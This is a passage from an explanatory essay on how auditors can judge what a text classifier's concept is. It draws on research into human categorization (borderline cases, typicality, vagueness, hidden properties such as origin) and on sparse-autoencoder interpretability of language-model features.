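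Even if the estimate is right, it solves only part of the auditor's problem. The debate about polysemantic neurons is mostly about unrelated meanings, such as cats and cars, but the filters that an auditor struggles to tell apart have related meanings. A neuron that responds to all hostile messages and one that responds only to threats each have one main meaning, yet their strongest examples could be identical.

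Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), gives some idea of how well single neurons work as classifiers. They chose neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and the neurons' contributions to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, which is impressive for detectors that needed no training. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Labelled examples normally include harmless cases as well as harmful ones, unlike a list of top-activating passages.

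## Borderline cases: where membership is unsettled

People have to supply those labels, and competent readers sometimes disagree. Some will read the message "Sure, take my parking space again. I've been dying to show you my new hammer" as a threat made in a joking tone, and others as only a joke. An auditor who calls this message a borderline case could mean four different things.

A message may be called borderline because it scores close to the filter's threshold, but that describes the filter, and readers may have no doubts about the message. A nurse's message about a healing injury could score just under the threshold even though every reader knows it is harmless. A filter that looks for "you" and a weapon could also give a sarcastic message one of its highest scores, even if readers are unsure how to classify it.

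The auditor could instead mean that people disagree about the message, or that the same reader calls it a threat on Monday and a joke on Friday. Some of this uncertainty disappears when readers learn more, for example that the sender and the recipient are brothers who joke like this every week. But some might remain even if they knew everything about the two people, in which case there may be no fact about whether the message is a threat.

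*The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization* (Hampton, 2000) uses a medical example to illustrate the difference between a missing fact and an unclear concept. When doctors know an illness only as a cluster of symptoms, a patient with some of them can be a borderline case because nobody has settled how many are enough. Once researchers find the organism that causes the illness, a patient is borderline only if tests fail to show whether the organism is present.

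### How often people disagree, and change their minds

*Natural categories* by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, the study that found disagreement over bookends, measured both how much people disagreed with each other and how often they changed their minds. Thirty Princeton students answered 540 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and answered them again a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. They disagreed and changed their minds mostly about items whose typicality fell between those extremes.

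*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports that, overall, 17% of the answers went against the majority and 12% changed after a month. These averages include many easy questions. For atypical items, people changed their answers as much as 25% of the time.

Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 60 students and a higher proportion of borderline items. On average, the students changed 16% of their answers about fish, sports and tools. The test also covered less familiar categories, such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight of the 132 items received the same answer from every student both times, including goldfish, tennis and hammers.

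Disagreement of this kind can easily disappear from a filter's training data. Suppose 60% of competent readers would call the sarcastic message a threat. If a company asks five competent readers at random and keeps only the majority's answer, the label will be "threat" about 68% of the time. Two such panels would give the message different labels about 43% of the time, but the engineers would see only one label from each panel, with no sign of doubt. If the company kept all five votes, they would be split about 91% of the time, and the auditor could then see that the message was a hard case.

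### How membership follows typicality

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data to find out how closely membership follows typicality. He used 482 items from 17 categories. If people accept an item when it is similar enough to a prototype, and their thresholds vary a little, the share who accept it should rise with its typicality along an S-shaped curve. The curve he fitted was

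share who say yes = Φ(0.57 × typicality − 2.91)

Typicality here runs from about 1 to 10, after a correction for differences between the categories' lists. The function Φ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, which is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of that number. The curve predicts that 12% of people will accept an item with a typicality of 3, 48% an item at 5, 86% an item at 7 and 99% an item at 9. It is steepest in the middle, where going from 4 to 6 raises the share from 26% to 70%. Going from 8 to 10 raises it only from 95% to just under 100%.

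The predicted and actual shares of people who accepted each item had a correlation of 0.93, and still 0.85 among the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted. But the fit varied between categories. Typicality predicted membership almost perfectly for birds, while candidates for fish with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 were accepted by anywhere from 20% to 90% of people.

Hampton found 36 items that lay far from the curve and asked 20 more students about all the items to find out why. Unfamiliar things, such as lampreys, tended to get lower typicality ratings than their membership warranted. People rated things loosely associated with a category, such as orange juice with fruit or fever with disease, as fairly typical but often denied that they were members. Other outliers were things whose appearance is at odds with their nature. People rated whales and seals as more typical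 of fish than their low acceptance would suggest, and tomatoes as less typical of fruit than their acceptance would suggest. People were also less likely to accept a manufactured item that fitted another category better, as a refrigerator fits "appliance" better than "furniture".

Hampton thought of these explanations after seeing which items were unusual, so some may partly fit noise, although the new answers supported them. People's talk of technical membership may also mean less than it seems to. The students could say that an item was "only technically speaking" a member, or that it was "technically speaking" not one, and different students gave each of these answers for sharks, seahorses and stingrays.

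He also speculates about why typicality and membership can diverge. Asking how typical something is of a category presupposes that it belongs, so people attend to whatever separates good members from poor ones. If someone asks how typical Sydney is as an American city, the listener will probably compare its size and skyline with those of American cities and ignore its location. A list of a filter's highest-scoring messages can mislead in the same way, as in the example where the top twelve threats all contained an insult.

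### One top ten, two thresholds

Hampton argues that a prototype concept needs three parts: a description made of weighted properties, a rule for measuring how similar an item is to that description, and a threshold. Two people, or two filters, can share the first two but have different thresholds.

Suppose two filters use the same description and similarity function, and score every message from 0 to 10. One flags messages that score above 4, and the other flags those above 6. Last month's ten highest-scoring messages all scored above 9, so the two filters have the same top ten.

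| Message | Score | Threshold of 4 | Threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I know where you park and I'll be there tonight with a hammer" | 9.7 | Threat | Threat |
| "Lovely shop. Shame if it burned down" | 6.8 | Threat | Threat |
| "Sure, take my parking space again. I've been dying to show you my new hammer" | 5.5 | Threat | Harmless |
| "You'll be sorry you said that" | 4.6 | Threat | Harmless |
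| "You are a coward" | 2.1 | Harmless | Harmless |

The filters disagree on every message that scores between 4 and 6. If 200 of last month's 100,000 messages scored above 6 and another 300 scored between 4 and 6, one filter would flag 500 messages and the other 200. The auditor can't tell from the top ten which filter the service is using.

An auditor who can see the scores and choose which messages to test can find the threshold by repeated halving, as with the number device. For 100,000 messages ranked by score, this takes at most 17 tests.

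Without such tests, people seem to infer a threshold from how varied the examples are. In his 2000 chapter, Hampton describes an experiment by Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak in which people learned to recognise the work of two abstract painters. When a new picture was equally far from both painters' work, people tended to assign it to the painter whose pictures varied more. A random sample of flagged messages would give an auditor similar information about the filter's breadth, but a top-ten list would not.

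### Different cut-offs and different criteria

People who label messages may disagree about which criteria matter, as well as where to set the threshold. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) separates these two sources of disagreement, using sports as an example. Two people may agree that a sport must be strenuous but disagree about how strenuous. Or one may care about physical effort and the other about rules and competition.

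These two sources produce different patterns of answers. If everyone judges by effort, and hiking takes more effort than darts, a person can accept both, neither, or hiking alone. Someone who accepts darts alone must be using another criterion or have made a slip. Verheyen and Storms therefore looked for groups of people who ranked the items differently, allowing for some randomness in each answer. They had 250 students judge 24 items in each of eight categories. In five categories, a model with two or more groups fitted the answers better than a model with one. For sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time and hiking only 40%, while the other group did the reverse.

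An auditor can apply the same reasoning to filters. The filter with a threshold of 4 flags everything that the filter with a threshold of 6 flags, and more. If each of two filters flags a message that the other lets through, a difference in threshold alone cannot explain the disagreement.

The criteria can also change within one person. When Verheyen, White and Égré applied this kind of model to their students' two sessions, it placed 73% of the students in a different group the second time for at least one of the six categories. Some of these changes may be noise, since the model had only 20 or 24 answers per category, and a student who fitted both groups about equally well could switch by chance. But if even half of the changes are real, the same labeller will sometimes apply different criteria when asked twice.

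Telling labellers what the labels are for may not make their judgements more consistent. In an experiment Hampton reports in *Concepts as Prototypes*, some people classified items for a quasi-legal purpose, such as deciding which objects count as tools or furniture for import tax. Others had to put items where most people would expect to find them. Neither group was more consistent over time than people who were given no purpose.

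### Agreeing on the properties without agreeing on the cases

People who describe a concept in the same way do not necessarily sort cases in the same way, so having all the service's reviewers accept one description of a threat might not settle which cases count. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2016) asked students in Sicily to rate, for each of six categories, how typical 12 items were and how important 12 properties were. The students repeated the ratings two weeks later. The researchers excluded some students whose answers were erratic or looked copied, which left 20.

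Each student's typicality ratings correlated 0.62 on average across the two sessions, compared with 0.37 between different students. For the properties, the figures were 0.60 and 0.32. The students therefore had fairly stable views of their own. Hampton and Passanisi then tested whether, among all 190 pairs of students, those who agreed more about a category's properties also agreed more about its items. The correlation was 0.07, no higher than the 0.09 between agreement about one category's properties and agreement about an unrelated category's items. Their four other samples showed no reliable link either.

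Typicality is not the same as membership, so Djalal, Hampton and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship between Extensions and Intensions in Categorization*, repeated the test with yes-or-no judgements. They again found correlations close to zero. But in a more direct test, the properties that each person named or endorsed predicted that person's own judgements better than other people's. In the larger of the two studies, the link between properties and judgements was stronger than in any of 1,000 comparisons in which the researchers shuffled the judgements among participants.

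So the properties people have in mind do seem to affect how they classify. The comparison of pairs used noisy measures of how similar two people are, and the noise would hide a weak link. It also missed the effect because people can agree on the properties and disagree about which items have them. Two people may both think that a sport takes physical effort, yet only one may think that darts does. Similarly, two reviewers could both accept "expresses an intention to harm the reader" as the definition of a threat and still disagree about whether the hammer message expresses any intention.

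### What counts as an error if the intended concept is vague

The filter's own concept can have a sharp boundary even if the intended one does not. The message "I will come and hurt you in *n* days" is a threat when *n* = 1 and reads as a joke when *n* = 30,000, or about 82 years. One extra day never seems enough to turn a threat into a joke, but if it never is, the message is still a threat at *n* = 30,000. This is a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else. A filter that labels both ends correctly and uses a fixed threshold must change its label at some particular day.

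Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct day for the label to change. Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have precise meanings that nobody fully knows. On this view, there is a last day on which the message is a threat. If a filter's last "threat" label falls on a different day, some of its labels are wrong, although nobody can tell which.

According to supervaluation theory, a vague word like "threat" can reasonably be made precise in many ways. A message is definitely a threat if it counts as one under all of them, definitely not a threat if it counts as one under none, and otherwise falls in a gap where neither label is an error. Fuzzy logic instead lets a message be a threat to some degree between 0 and 1.

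Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 messages, of which 950 are clear cases that the filter labels correctly. The other 50 are borderline, and on 30 of them the filter disagrees with the majority of reviewers. If a hidden line separates threats from harmless messages, the filter has made between 0 and 50 errors, because the majority may also be wrong. If the 50 messages fall in a gap between the two categories, it has made none. If each is a threat to degree 0.5, both labels are equally far from the truth, so the 30 mismatches are no worse than the 20 matches. But if a message is a threat to degree 0.9, labelling it harmless is much further from the truth than labelling it a threat.

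Hampton's experiments bear on this dispute but don't settle it. He asked people why they had called certain items "intermediate". They chose lack of knowledge about the item 25% of the time, and 31% of the time they said it depended on whether the category was meant in a broad or a narrow sense. This suggests that people do not see all vagueness as ignorance. Williamson could reply that people can be ignorant of a word's exact meaning without realising it.

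The gap view would be most useful to an auditor if people could reliably say which cases are clear. Hampton and a student, Bayo Aina, tested whether they can. People who could answer only yes or no gave the same answer a week later 83% of the time. Others could choose "definitely yes", "possibly" or "definitely no". When the last two options were counted as one answer, these people's answers matched 84% of the time, so they were hardly more consistent about which items definitely belonged than the first group was about which items belonged. Of the 28 people who had three options, 27 switched at least one item between "definitely yes" and "definitely no". An auditor would therefore do better to ask several reviewers twice than to accept one reviewer's word that a case is clear.

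In standard fuzzy logic, the degree to which something belongs to "a sport and a game" is the lower of the degrees to which it belongs to "sport" and to "game". Yet Hampton found that people called chess a sport which is a game while denying that it is a sport. The gap view cannot easily explain this, because anything that is definitely both must definitely be a sport. So neither theory accurately describes how people combine categories, although either could still be a sensible way to score a filter.

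The service can also remove some of the vagueness by adopting a stricter definition. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit, which excluded Pluto. The service could similarly rule that any mention of a weapon in a quarrel counts as a threat, whatever the tone. The sarcastic message would then have a correct label, but only because the service had replaced its original concept with a more precise one.

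### Near-miss pairs

Even when a concept is vague, an auditor can test whether the filter puts its boundary in a reasonable place. One way is to write near-miss pairs, each made of two items that differ in one respect and clearly fall on opposite sides of the intended boundary. For example, "I'll bring my hammer tonight and fix your shelf" is a kind offer, and "I'll bring my hammer tonight and fix your face" is a threat.

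Because a near-miss pair holds most properties constant, the auditor can use it to distinguish filters that the original twelve threats could not. A filter that checks only for mentions of the reader and a weapon will flag both hammer messages. A filter that flags all hostile messages may handle that pair correctly, but it will probably fail on "I hope somebody breaks your legs" and "I'll have somebody break your legs", because both are hostile but only the second expresses an intention.

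A filter that ignores the difference within a pair gives both messages the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Over many such pairs, it would label 50% of the messages correctly but never both messages in a pair.

But changing one word can change more than one property. Unlike the shelf, the face is a body part, so a filter might pass the test by looking for body parts near the word "fix". The auditor could check for this by adding a harmless message, "I'll bring my make-up kit tonight and fix your face". Researchers who test language models call a group of small variations on one test item a contrast set. It can also include changes that should not change the label, such as a misspelling.

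The pairs work only if people agree on both labels. If the auditor replaces the hammer with an umbrella or a rolled-up newspaper, the message may be a borderline case, where a mismatch may not be an error. Good pairs therefore have one message on each side of the borderline region. If the harmless message in each pair scores below 4 and the threat above 6, the filters with thresholds of 4 and 6 will both pass. Choosing between them then depends on how the service weighs missed threats against false alarms.

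For the device that accepts numbers from some threshold up, a single pair, such as 52 rejected and 53 accepted, determines every label. Messages vary in many ways at once, so the boundary between accepted and rejected messages can be crossed in many places. If a filter considers just 20 properties, each present or absent, there are 20 × 2<sup>19</sup>, or 10,485,760, pairs of combinations that differ in exactly one property. An auditor who writes 500 different pairs has tested about one in 21,000 of them. If the filter makes an exception for one combination, only 20 of the possible pairs include it. The auditor would need far fewer pairs if they knew, for example, that the filter adds up weighted properties, but a neural network does not necessarily work that way.

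## Hidden properties: membership that appearance does not decide

An auditor can write a near-miss pair only if the difference between the two messages can be put into their text. Some messages differ only in ways the text doesn't show. "I'll be there when you get home" is a kindness from a husband, but it may be a threat from an ex-husband whom a court has ordered to stay away. Nobody can tell which it is by reading the message more carefully.

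### An argument against trusting appearances

Murphy and Medin's theory-theory suggests a general reason to be wary of displayed examples. If people classify partly by what they know about where things come from and what makes them as they are, we can argue as follows:

1. Some concepts apply to an item because of its origin, its causes or its inner structure.
2. A display of examples, such as a page of photographs or messages, need not show any of these.
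3. Therefore, an item outside such a concept can look the same in the display as an item that falls under it.
4. Therefore, a set of examples can look right and still come from the wrong concept.

A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, so a classifier that accepts only genuine notes and one that also accepts perfect forgeries could display the same twelve photographs. In Hampton's example, white hair, a rocking chair and home-made cookies make a woman a typical grandmother, but she is a grandmother only if one of her children has a child.

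The second premise is hard to deny. The first is clearly true of "genuine banknote" and "grandmother", which have explicit definitions. Philosophers and psychologists have disagreed about how far it holds for everyday concepts such as water, birds and fruit.

### What people call water

The best-known thought experiment on this question is Twin Earth, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1975. He imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical compound, which he called XYZ. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. According to the online philosophy conference Minds Online, the standard answer among philosophers is that XYZ is not water.

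Putnam thought that the word "water" already referred to different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth in 1750, when nobody on either planet could have told the two apart. This would have been so even for an Englishman and his Twin Earth double who had the same thoughts and experiences. On this account, examples help fix an extension, because on Earth "water" applies to whatever is the same kind of liquid as the samples people there have called "water". But the samples fix it through their chemistry, and a photograph of a lake would not show which of the two liquids the lake contained.

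In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt compared this account with how people use the word "water". She listed liquids that contain H<sub>2</sub>O and liquids that merely resemble water, and found that people's beliefs about H<sub>2</sub>O only partly explained what they called water. Tea, for example, is almost entirely H<sub>2</sub>O, but people don't call it water. Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala (2009), in *Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm*, mention a reply by Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues, who suggested that the ambiguity of the word "water" had confused Malt's participants.

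Even without that reply, Malt's finding does little to weaken the first premise. Tea contains H<sub>2</sub>O but is not water, so containing H<sub>2</sub>O is not enough to make a liquid water, whereas Putnam asked whether a liquid could be water without it. Malt's participants also considered where a liquid came from and what people use it for. Her results count against the view that chemistry alone decides whether a liquid is water, but origin and use are hidden properties too, since a photograph of a glass of clear liquid shows neither.

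### A coin or a pizza

In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips reported experiments in which people's judgements of membership differed from their judgements of similarity. In one, participants imagined a round object with a diameter halfway between the largest quarter (a US coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. One group decided which of the two it was, and another decided which it was more similar to. Rips used several such pairs, each with one category that varies little and one that varies a lot. Across all the pairs, 63% of the first group's answers put the object in the more variable category, like pizzas, but 69% of the second group's answers called it more similar to the less variable one, like quarters.

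The similarity judgements make sense if people compare sizes. Suppose a quarter is 1 inch across and the smallest pizza is 5 inches, so the object halfway between them is 3 inches. *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments* (Thibaut and Dupont, 1997) explains that the object is then 2 inches away from every quarter, but more than 2 inches away from all except the smallest pizzas. With equal numbers of stored quarters and pizzas, the generalized context model would therefore favour the quarter. People who chose the pizza presumably used their knowledge that the law fixes the size of a coin, while a cook can make a pizza of any size.

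Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that the two judgements differed only when participants thought aloud as they classified. Even in the version closest to Rips's, the difference was smaller than in his experiment, with 67% putting the object in the variable category and the similarity judgements splitting evenly. When the description also mentioned a typical property of the less variable category, such as a silver colour for the coin, the difference almost disappeared. In that case, 77% put the object in the less variable category and 74% judged it more similar to that category.

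Hampton adds that different similarity thresholds for the two categories could produce Rips's result without any knowledge of laws or causes. Suppose the object's similarity is 0.5 to quarters and 0.4 to pizzas. If an item needs a similarity of 0.9 to count as a quarter but only 0.3 to count as a pizza, the object is more similar to quarters but counts as a pizza.

The experiment is also a poor test of hidden properties, because size is visible. A display of fifty coins would show how little they vary in size, although a single coin doesn't.

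### Animals that turn into other animals

Frank Keil's studies of children, also published in 1989, separated appearance from origin more cleanly. As JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences* describes, he told children stories in which people turned one thing into another, such as a raccoon into a skunk or a tire into a shoe. In JoVE's demonstration of the method, doctors shave off some of the raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and give it a sack of smelly stuff. Younger children tended to say it was now a skunk. Zhang, She and colleagues, in *You are what you're for* (2023), quote a kindergartner who explained that it looked, smelled, acted and sounded like one. Older children said it was still a raccoon, but they were much more willing to accept that a tire had become a shoe.

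Rakoczy and Cacchione (2018) say that children firmly resist such changes from the age of four or five, which is younger than Keil's results suggest.

Psychologists use the term "essentialism" for the belief that a hidden nature makes an animal what it is. People can hold this belief without knowing what the hidden nature is. *Childhood essentialism* (2025), a review of this research, calls the essence a placeholder and compares the evidence for the belief to the indirect, gravitational evidence for planets around other stars. The people who decide what a classifier should detect may therefore have in mind a property they could not describe to an auditor.

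Rips gave adults a story in which toxic waste changes a bird-like creature until it looks and acts like an insect, though it still mates with its original kind and has bird-like young. Participants judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. In another story, a bird-like creature matures into an insect-like adult. Participants judged the young form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Hampton concedes that different thresholds can't explain these results, since both stories used the same categories and differed only in the cause of the change.

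He had other doubts, including that participants might have felt obliged to vary their answers because each of them answered every question. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, tested this by running new versions of the experiment. Their first 32 participants rated each creature on a scale from 1 (the original animal) to 10 (the new one). When an accident had caused the change, the ratings averaged 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership, much as Rips had found. But the membership average combined two opposed groups, with 20 people keeping the creature in its original category and 12 moving it to the new one. When different people answered the two questions, the typicality and membership ratings no longer diverged.

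A third experiment asked people to choose a category both before and after the change. Across the three experiments, 110 participants judged membership and knew what the creature's young looked like. Of these, 68 consistently went by looks and behaviour, 31 consistently held that an accident doesn't change what an animal is, and 11 fitted no pattern. Only seven people gave the full set of answers that Rips had predicted for both kinds of story.

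The 68 may still have considered hidden properties. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 people who moved the creature to its new category sometimes mentioned its young or the cause of the change in explaining their answers. Hampton and colleagues suggest that many participants saw the new behaviour as a sign that the creature's insides had changed too. One person reasoned that a giraffe's behaviour depends on its long neck, so a giraffe without one was now more likely to be a camel. Older children had no such reason to think that the insides of Keil's raccoon had changed, because the doctors had mostly altered its surface.

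Information about the creature's young also affected people's choices somewhat. In the third experiment, people chose the new category after the change 84% of the time if they knew that the young looked like the original animal, and 95% of the time if the story didn't mention the young.

### When people disregard parentage

Hampton's *Similarity and Categorization* describes a case that is awkward for essentialism. Participants read about an animal that was born to two zebras, was fed a special diet as it grew, and now looked and behaved just like a horse, with a plain brown coat. Only a third agreed that it was really a zebra. Likewise, only a third said that a fruit from an orange tree was really an orange if unusual growing conditions had made it look and taste like a lemon.

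Hampton designed these cases to find properties that affect how typical an item is but not whether it is a member. After four rounds of improved materials and instructions, he still had great difficulty finding any. But he acknowledges that some participants may have thought a special diet could change an animal's nature. If so, they were again treating appearance as evidence of something hidden.

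The stories about zebras and toxic waste are far-fetched, so Braisby (2004), in *Similarity and Categorisation*, used genetically modified food instead. Forty students imagined buying salmon, apples, potatoes and chicken. Sometimes the food looked, felt, smelled and tasted right but had lost all the genetic properties specific to its kind, and sometimes it had kept those properties but lost the right look, feel, smell and taste. Two other groups answered the same questions while imagining they were sculptors or biologists.

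| Group | Accepted food with the right appearance and taste but the wrong genes | Accepted food with the right genes but the wrong appearance and taste |
|---|---|---|
| No role | 26% | 41% |
| Sculptor | 66% | 24% |
| Biologist | 26% | 52% |

Students without a role rated the food with the right appearance as more typical, but accepted the food with the right genes more often. The difference in acceptance could be due to chance, and 25 of the 40 students never gave answers that conflicted in this way. The effect of the roles was much larger. Students in the "sculptor" role accepted the food with the wrong genes about two and a half times as often as students in the "biologist" role.

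An auditor therefore has to know what an apple classifier is for before judging whether it matches the human concept. A still-life painter and an allergy clinic may both want apples, but only the clinic needs to consider their genes.

In *Feature integration in natural language concepts*, Hampton, Storms and colleagues found that a manufactured object's current function influenced how people classified it more than its appearance or its maker's intended function did. A photograph may not show an object's current function, such as whether a jar's owner uses it as a vase.

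### Similarity that includes hidden properties

Hampton's main reply to Rips is that similarity can depend on more than appearance. A prototype's weighted properties can include parentage and internal organs. A person may give these little weight when judging how typical an animal looks and much more when deciding what it is. Hampton and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Robert Goldstone in support. When Goldstone gave people Rips's stories and asked them to use all the available information to judge which species the changed animal was more like, their answers agreed with their judgements of membership.

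Thibaut and Dupont reached a similar conclusion with invented shapes. They taught 22 students two categories that differed in whether four "legs" were arranged as one and three or as two and two. Many of the shapes also had a conspicuous top that went with their category. The students then saw new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other.

Eleven of the 22 students had learned from examples in which neither top appeared in the wrong category. Ten of them classified the mixed shapes by their legs but judged them more similar to the category with the matching top. The other 11 students had already seen one mixed shape in each category, and only two of them did the same. Thibaut and Dupont suggest that people make the same kind of comparison in both tasks but sometimes use different properties for each.

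Pothos and colleagues tested the two theories against each other by varying how quickly creatures changed. If people classify by similarity, they should be more likely to say that a creature is still the same kind after a gradual change, because each stage resembles the one before. If people believe in essences, they should be less likely to say so after a gradual change over generations, because it resembles the evolution of a new species. People were more likely to say that imaginary space aliens were still the same kind after a gradual change than after a faster one, but the result was reversed for animals from Earth. Pothos and colleagues conclude that people rely more on essences when a case fits what they already know about the world.

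Both sides of this dispute accept that parentage can affect whether an animal is a zebra. They disagree about whether the mind treats parentage as decisive or as one heavily weighted property among others. Either way, an auditor can't tell from a photograph of a brown animal who its parents were.

### Knowledge that stored cases do not contain

Hidden properties pose a particular problem for the view that people classify by remembered cases. In *Is there an exemplar theory of concepts?*, Murphy (2016) reviews a range of findings about human concepts and argues that nobody has proposed an exemplar explanation for them. He accepts that remembered cases matter in some judgements and in experiments where people learn new categories, but concludes that there is no exemplar theory of human concepts in a broad sense.

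Mules are a difficult case for exemplar theories. Many people know that a mule has a horse for a mother and a donkey for a father because somebody told them this general fact, although they have never seen any sign of it in a mule. An exemplar theorist could reply that people attach the fact to each mule they remember, but this doesn't explain how someone who has never seen a mule can know it.

Exemplar theory does better with a later experiment by Rips and Allan Collins. They showed participants how a property such as height was distributed in a group. If the group consists of ten-year-olds and their fathers, most people in it are either short or tall. Participants judged someone of average height to be more typical of such a group than someone as tall as a typical child or father, but less likely to belong to it. Hampton notes that exemplar models predict the likelihood judgements, because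 few stored cases are of average height, but not the typicality judgements.

Murphy's argument concerns the concept a nearest-neighbour filter is meant to apply. It doesn't affect how the filter works, since its engineers built it to use stored cases. If people's knowledge of threats includes general facts about why people make them, storing more messages may not be enough to bring the filter's concept closer to theirs.

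### The filter's own extension and the intended one

A filter's concept does not depend on hidden properties, because a fixed classifier calculates its label from its input. Identical inputs therefore receive the same label (or, if the filter includes a random step, the same chance of each label). A filter that receives only the text of a message cannot respond to anything about the sender's intention that the text does not reveal. An auditor who wants to know only which texts the filter flags can therefore ignore intention.

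Senders' intentions may still have influenced the filter during training. If the people who labelled the training messages knew what each sender had meant, training would have made the filter respond to wordings that tend to accompany real threats. The finished filter responds to those wordings whatever a new sender means by them.

The input includes everything the system receives, which may be more than the auditor sees. If the filter reads the time of each message but the auditor's printout leaves it out, the time is hidden from the auditor but can still affect the label.

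Putnam's example shows how a classifier's concept can stay the same while the intended one changes. Suppose engineers train a network to recognise water in photographs and install an exact copy on Twin Earth. The two networks give every photograph the same label, so they have the same concept. If the people on each planet use "water" as Putnam thinks they do, the original is usually right about lakes on Earth, and the copy is usually right by the standards of Twin Earth. But if someone takes the original to Twin Earth, it will label lakes of XYZ "water" and be wrong every time by Earth's standards, even though the network itself has not changed.

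The same mismatch can occur on Earth, in the messaging service. To measure it, we can count a message as a separate item each time someone sends it. Suppose people send "I'll be there when you get home" 1,000 times a month, and 10 of these are threats. A text-only filter makes 990 errors if it always flags this message, 10 if it never does, and about 500 if it flags half of them at random.

In general, if a share *p* of the sendings of a text are threats, the lowest error rate that a text-only filter can expect on that text is

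min(*p*, 1 − *p*)

More training data and a larger network cannot reduce this minimum.

An auditor who sees only the text faces the same limit. The message about the hammer could be a line from a play, sent by one actor to another for rehearsal. If all twelve of the filter's stored examples came from that play, they would look just like threats even though nobody had threatened anyone.

Whether this matters depends on what the service wants to detect. If it wants to catch any text that a stranger would read as a threat, the actor's message belongs in the category, and the text alone is enough to decide. If it wants to catch senders who mean harm, the auditor has to find out from another source, such as interviews or court records, what some senders meant before using their messages to test the filter.

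### Telling the system about the hidden property

The service could also give the filter more information, such as the sender's previous messages or a note about a court order. The input would then at least describe the property that had been missing. Language models can read such descriptions, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether two models would use this kind of information to classify things that had changed.

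The models were OpenAI's GPT-3 and BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Zhang and colleagues first gave them stories from earlier studies and compared their answers with the choice most people had made. On Keil's stories, GPT-3 agreed with people 49% of the time and BLOOM 42%. On the stories from *Metamorphosis*, the figures were 91% and 68%. Zhang and colleagues do not find the second result surprising, because the animals in those stories had changed in both looks and behaviour.

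They then wrote new stories that separated what a thing looks like from what it is for. In one, scientists perform a procedure to turn a chicken into a worm. The result still looks like a chicken, but it no longer produces eggs and only helps decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose made GPT-3 about 80 percentage points more likely to say it had become something new, while changing its appearance made a difference of only 11 points. For BLOOM, the figures were 15 and 6 points. In further experiments, purpose affected GPT-3's answers more than material did, and material affected them more than appearance.

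These percentages are out of date because current models are far more capable, but the set-up still shows what such a test can measure. A sentence in the story states that the creature no longer produces eggs, so the purpose is hidden only in the sense that someone looking at the creature would not see it. Without that sentence, the model could not respond to the loss.

*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) uses pictures to separate visible from invisible information. A model receives a photograph of a bear and a statement that all bears, some bears or simply "bears" have an invented property, such as the "T9 hormone". It then has to determine whether the pictured bear has that property. The photograph can help the model recognise the animal, but only the statement mentions the hormone. Because the property is invented, the model can't rely on facts about real bears from its training.

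In both designs, the system depends on what somebody has written about the hidden property. If the messaging service labels a sender as the recipient's brother, its filter can use that label to let through a joke about a hammer. But if a stranger takes over the brother's account and sends the same words as a threat, the filter receives the same input and lets the threat through.

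## Omissions: what a network feature's own examples leave out

A filter that receives the same input from a stranger and a brother treats them alike. Similarly, an auditor who studies network features only through the examples that activate them may be unable to tell two features apart, even with examples from every level of activation. The examples omit similar inputs that left the feature inactive, and the auditor may not be able to tell which of the examples' shared properties caused the activation.

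### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break neurons' activity down into a larger number of features. A language model represents each token at a given layer as a list of numbers. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies an autoencoder that converts these lists, which have 3,584 numbers each in Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, into the activations of 16,384 features.

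An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder multiplies the list by learned weights, adds a constant for each feature and replaces any negative result with zero. What remains is each feature's activation. The decoder holds a direction for each feature, which is another list of 3,584 numbers. It multiplies every direction by its feature's activation and adds up the results to reconstruct the original list. In the simplest design, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

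‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*

Here *a* is the original list, *â* is the reconstruction and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of feature *i*. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. Because of the penalty, typically fewer than 1% of the features are active for any one token. The formula does not require each feature to stand for one concept.

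### Similar inputs that leave a feature inactive

If a feature's examples are all threats, a reader will probably expect the feature to activate on other threats too. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested such expectations. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activated it, including the ten with the highest activations, and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts of the same kind. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. They gave the model no description of the feature, because in early trials automated descriptions were sometimes too general and led to less suitable texts.

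The main test used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on a middle layer of the small model Gemma 2 2B. Of the features examined, 1,347 scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, meaning that a language model could use a short description of the feature to pick out texts that activate it. Most of these features were also sensitive, but 82 of them (6%) activated on at most half of the similar texts, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth.

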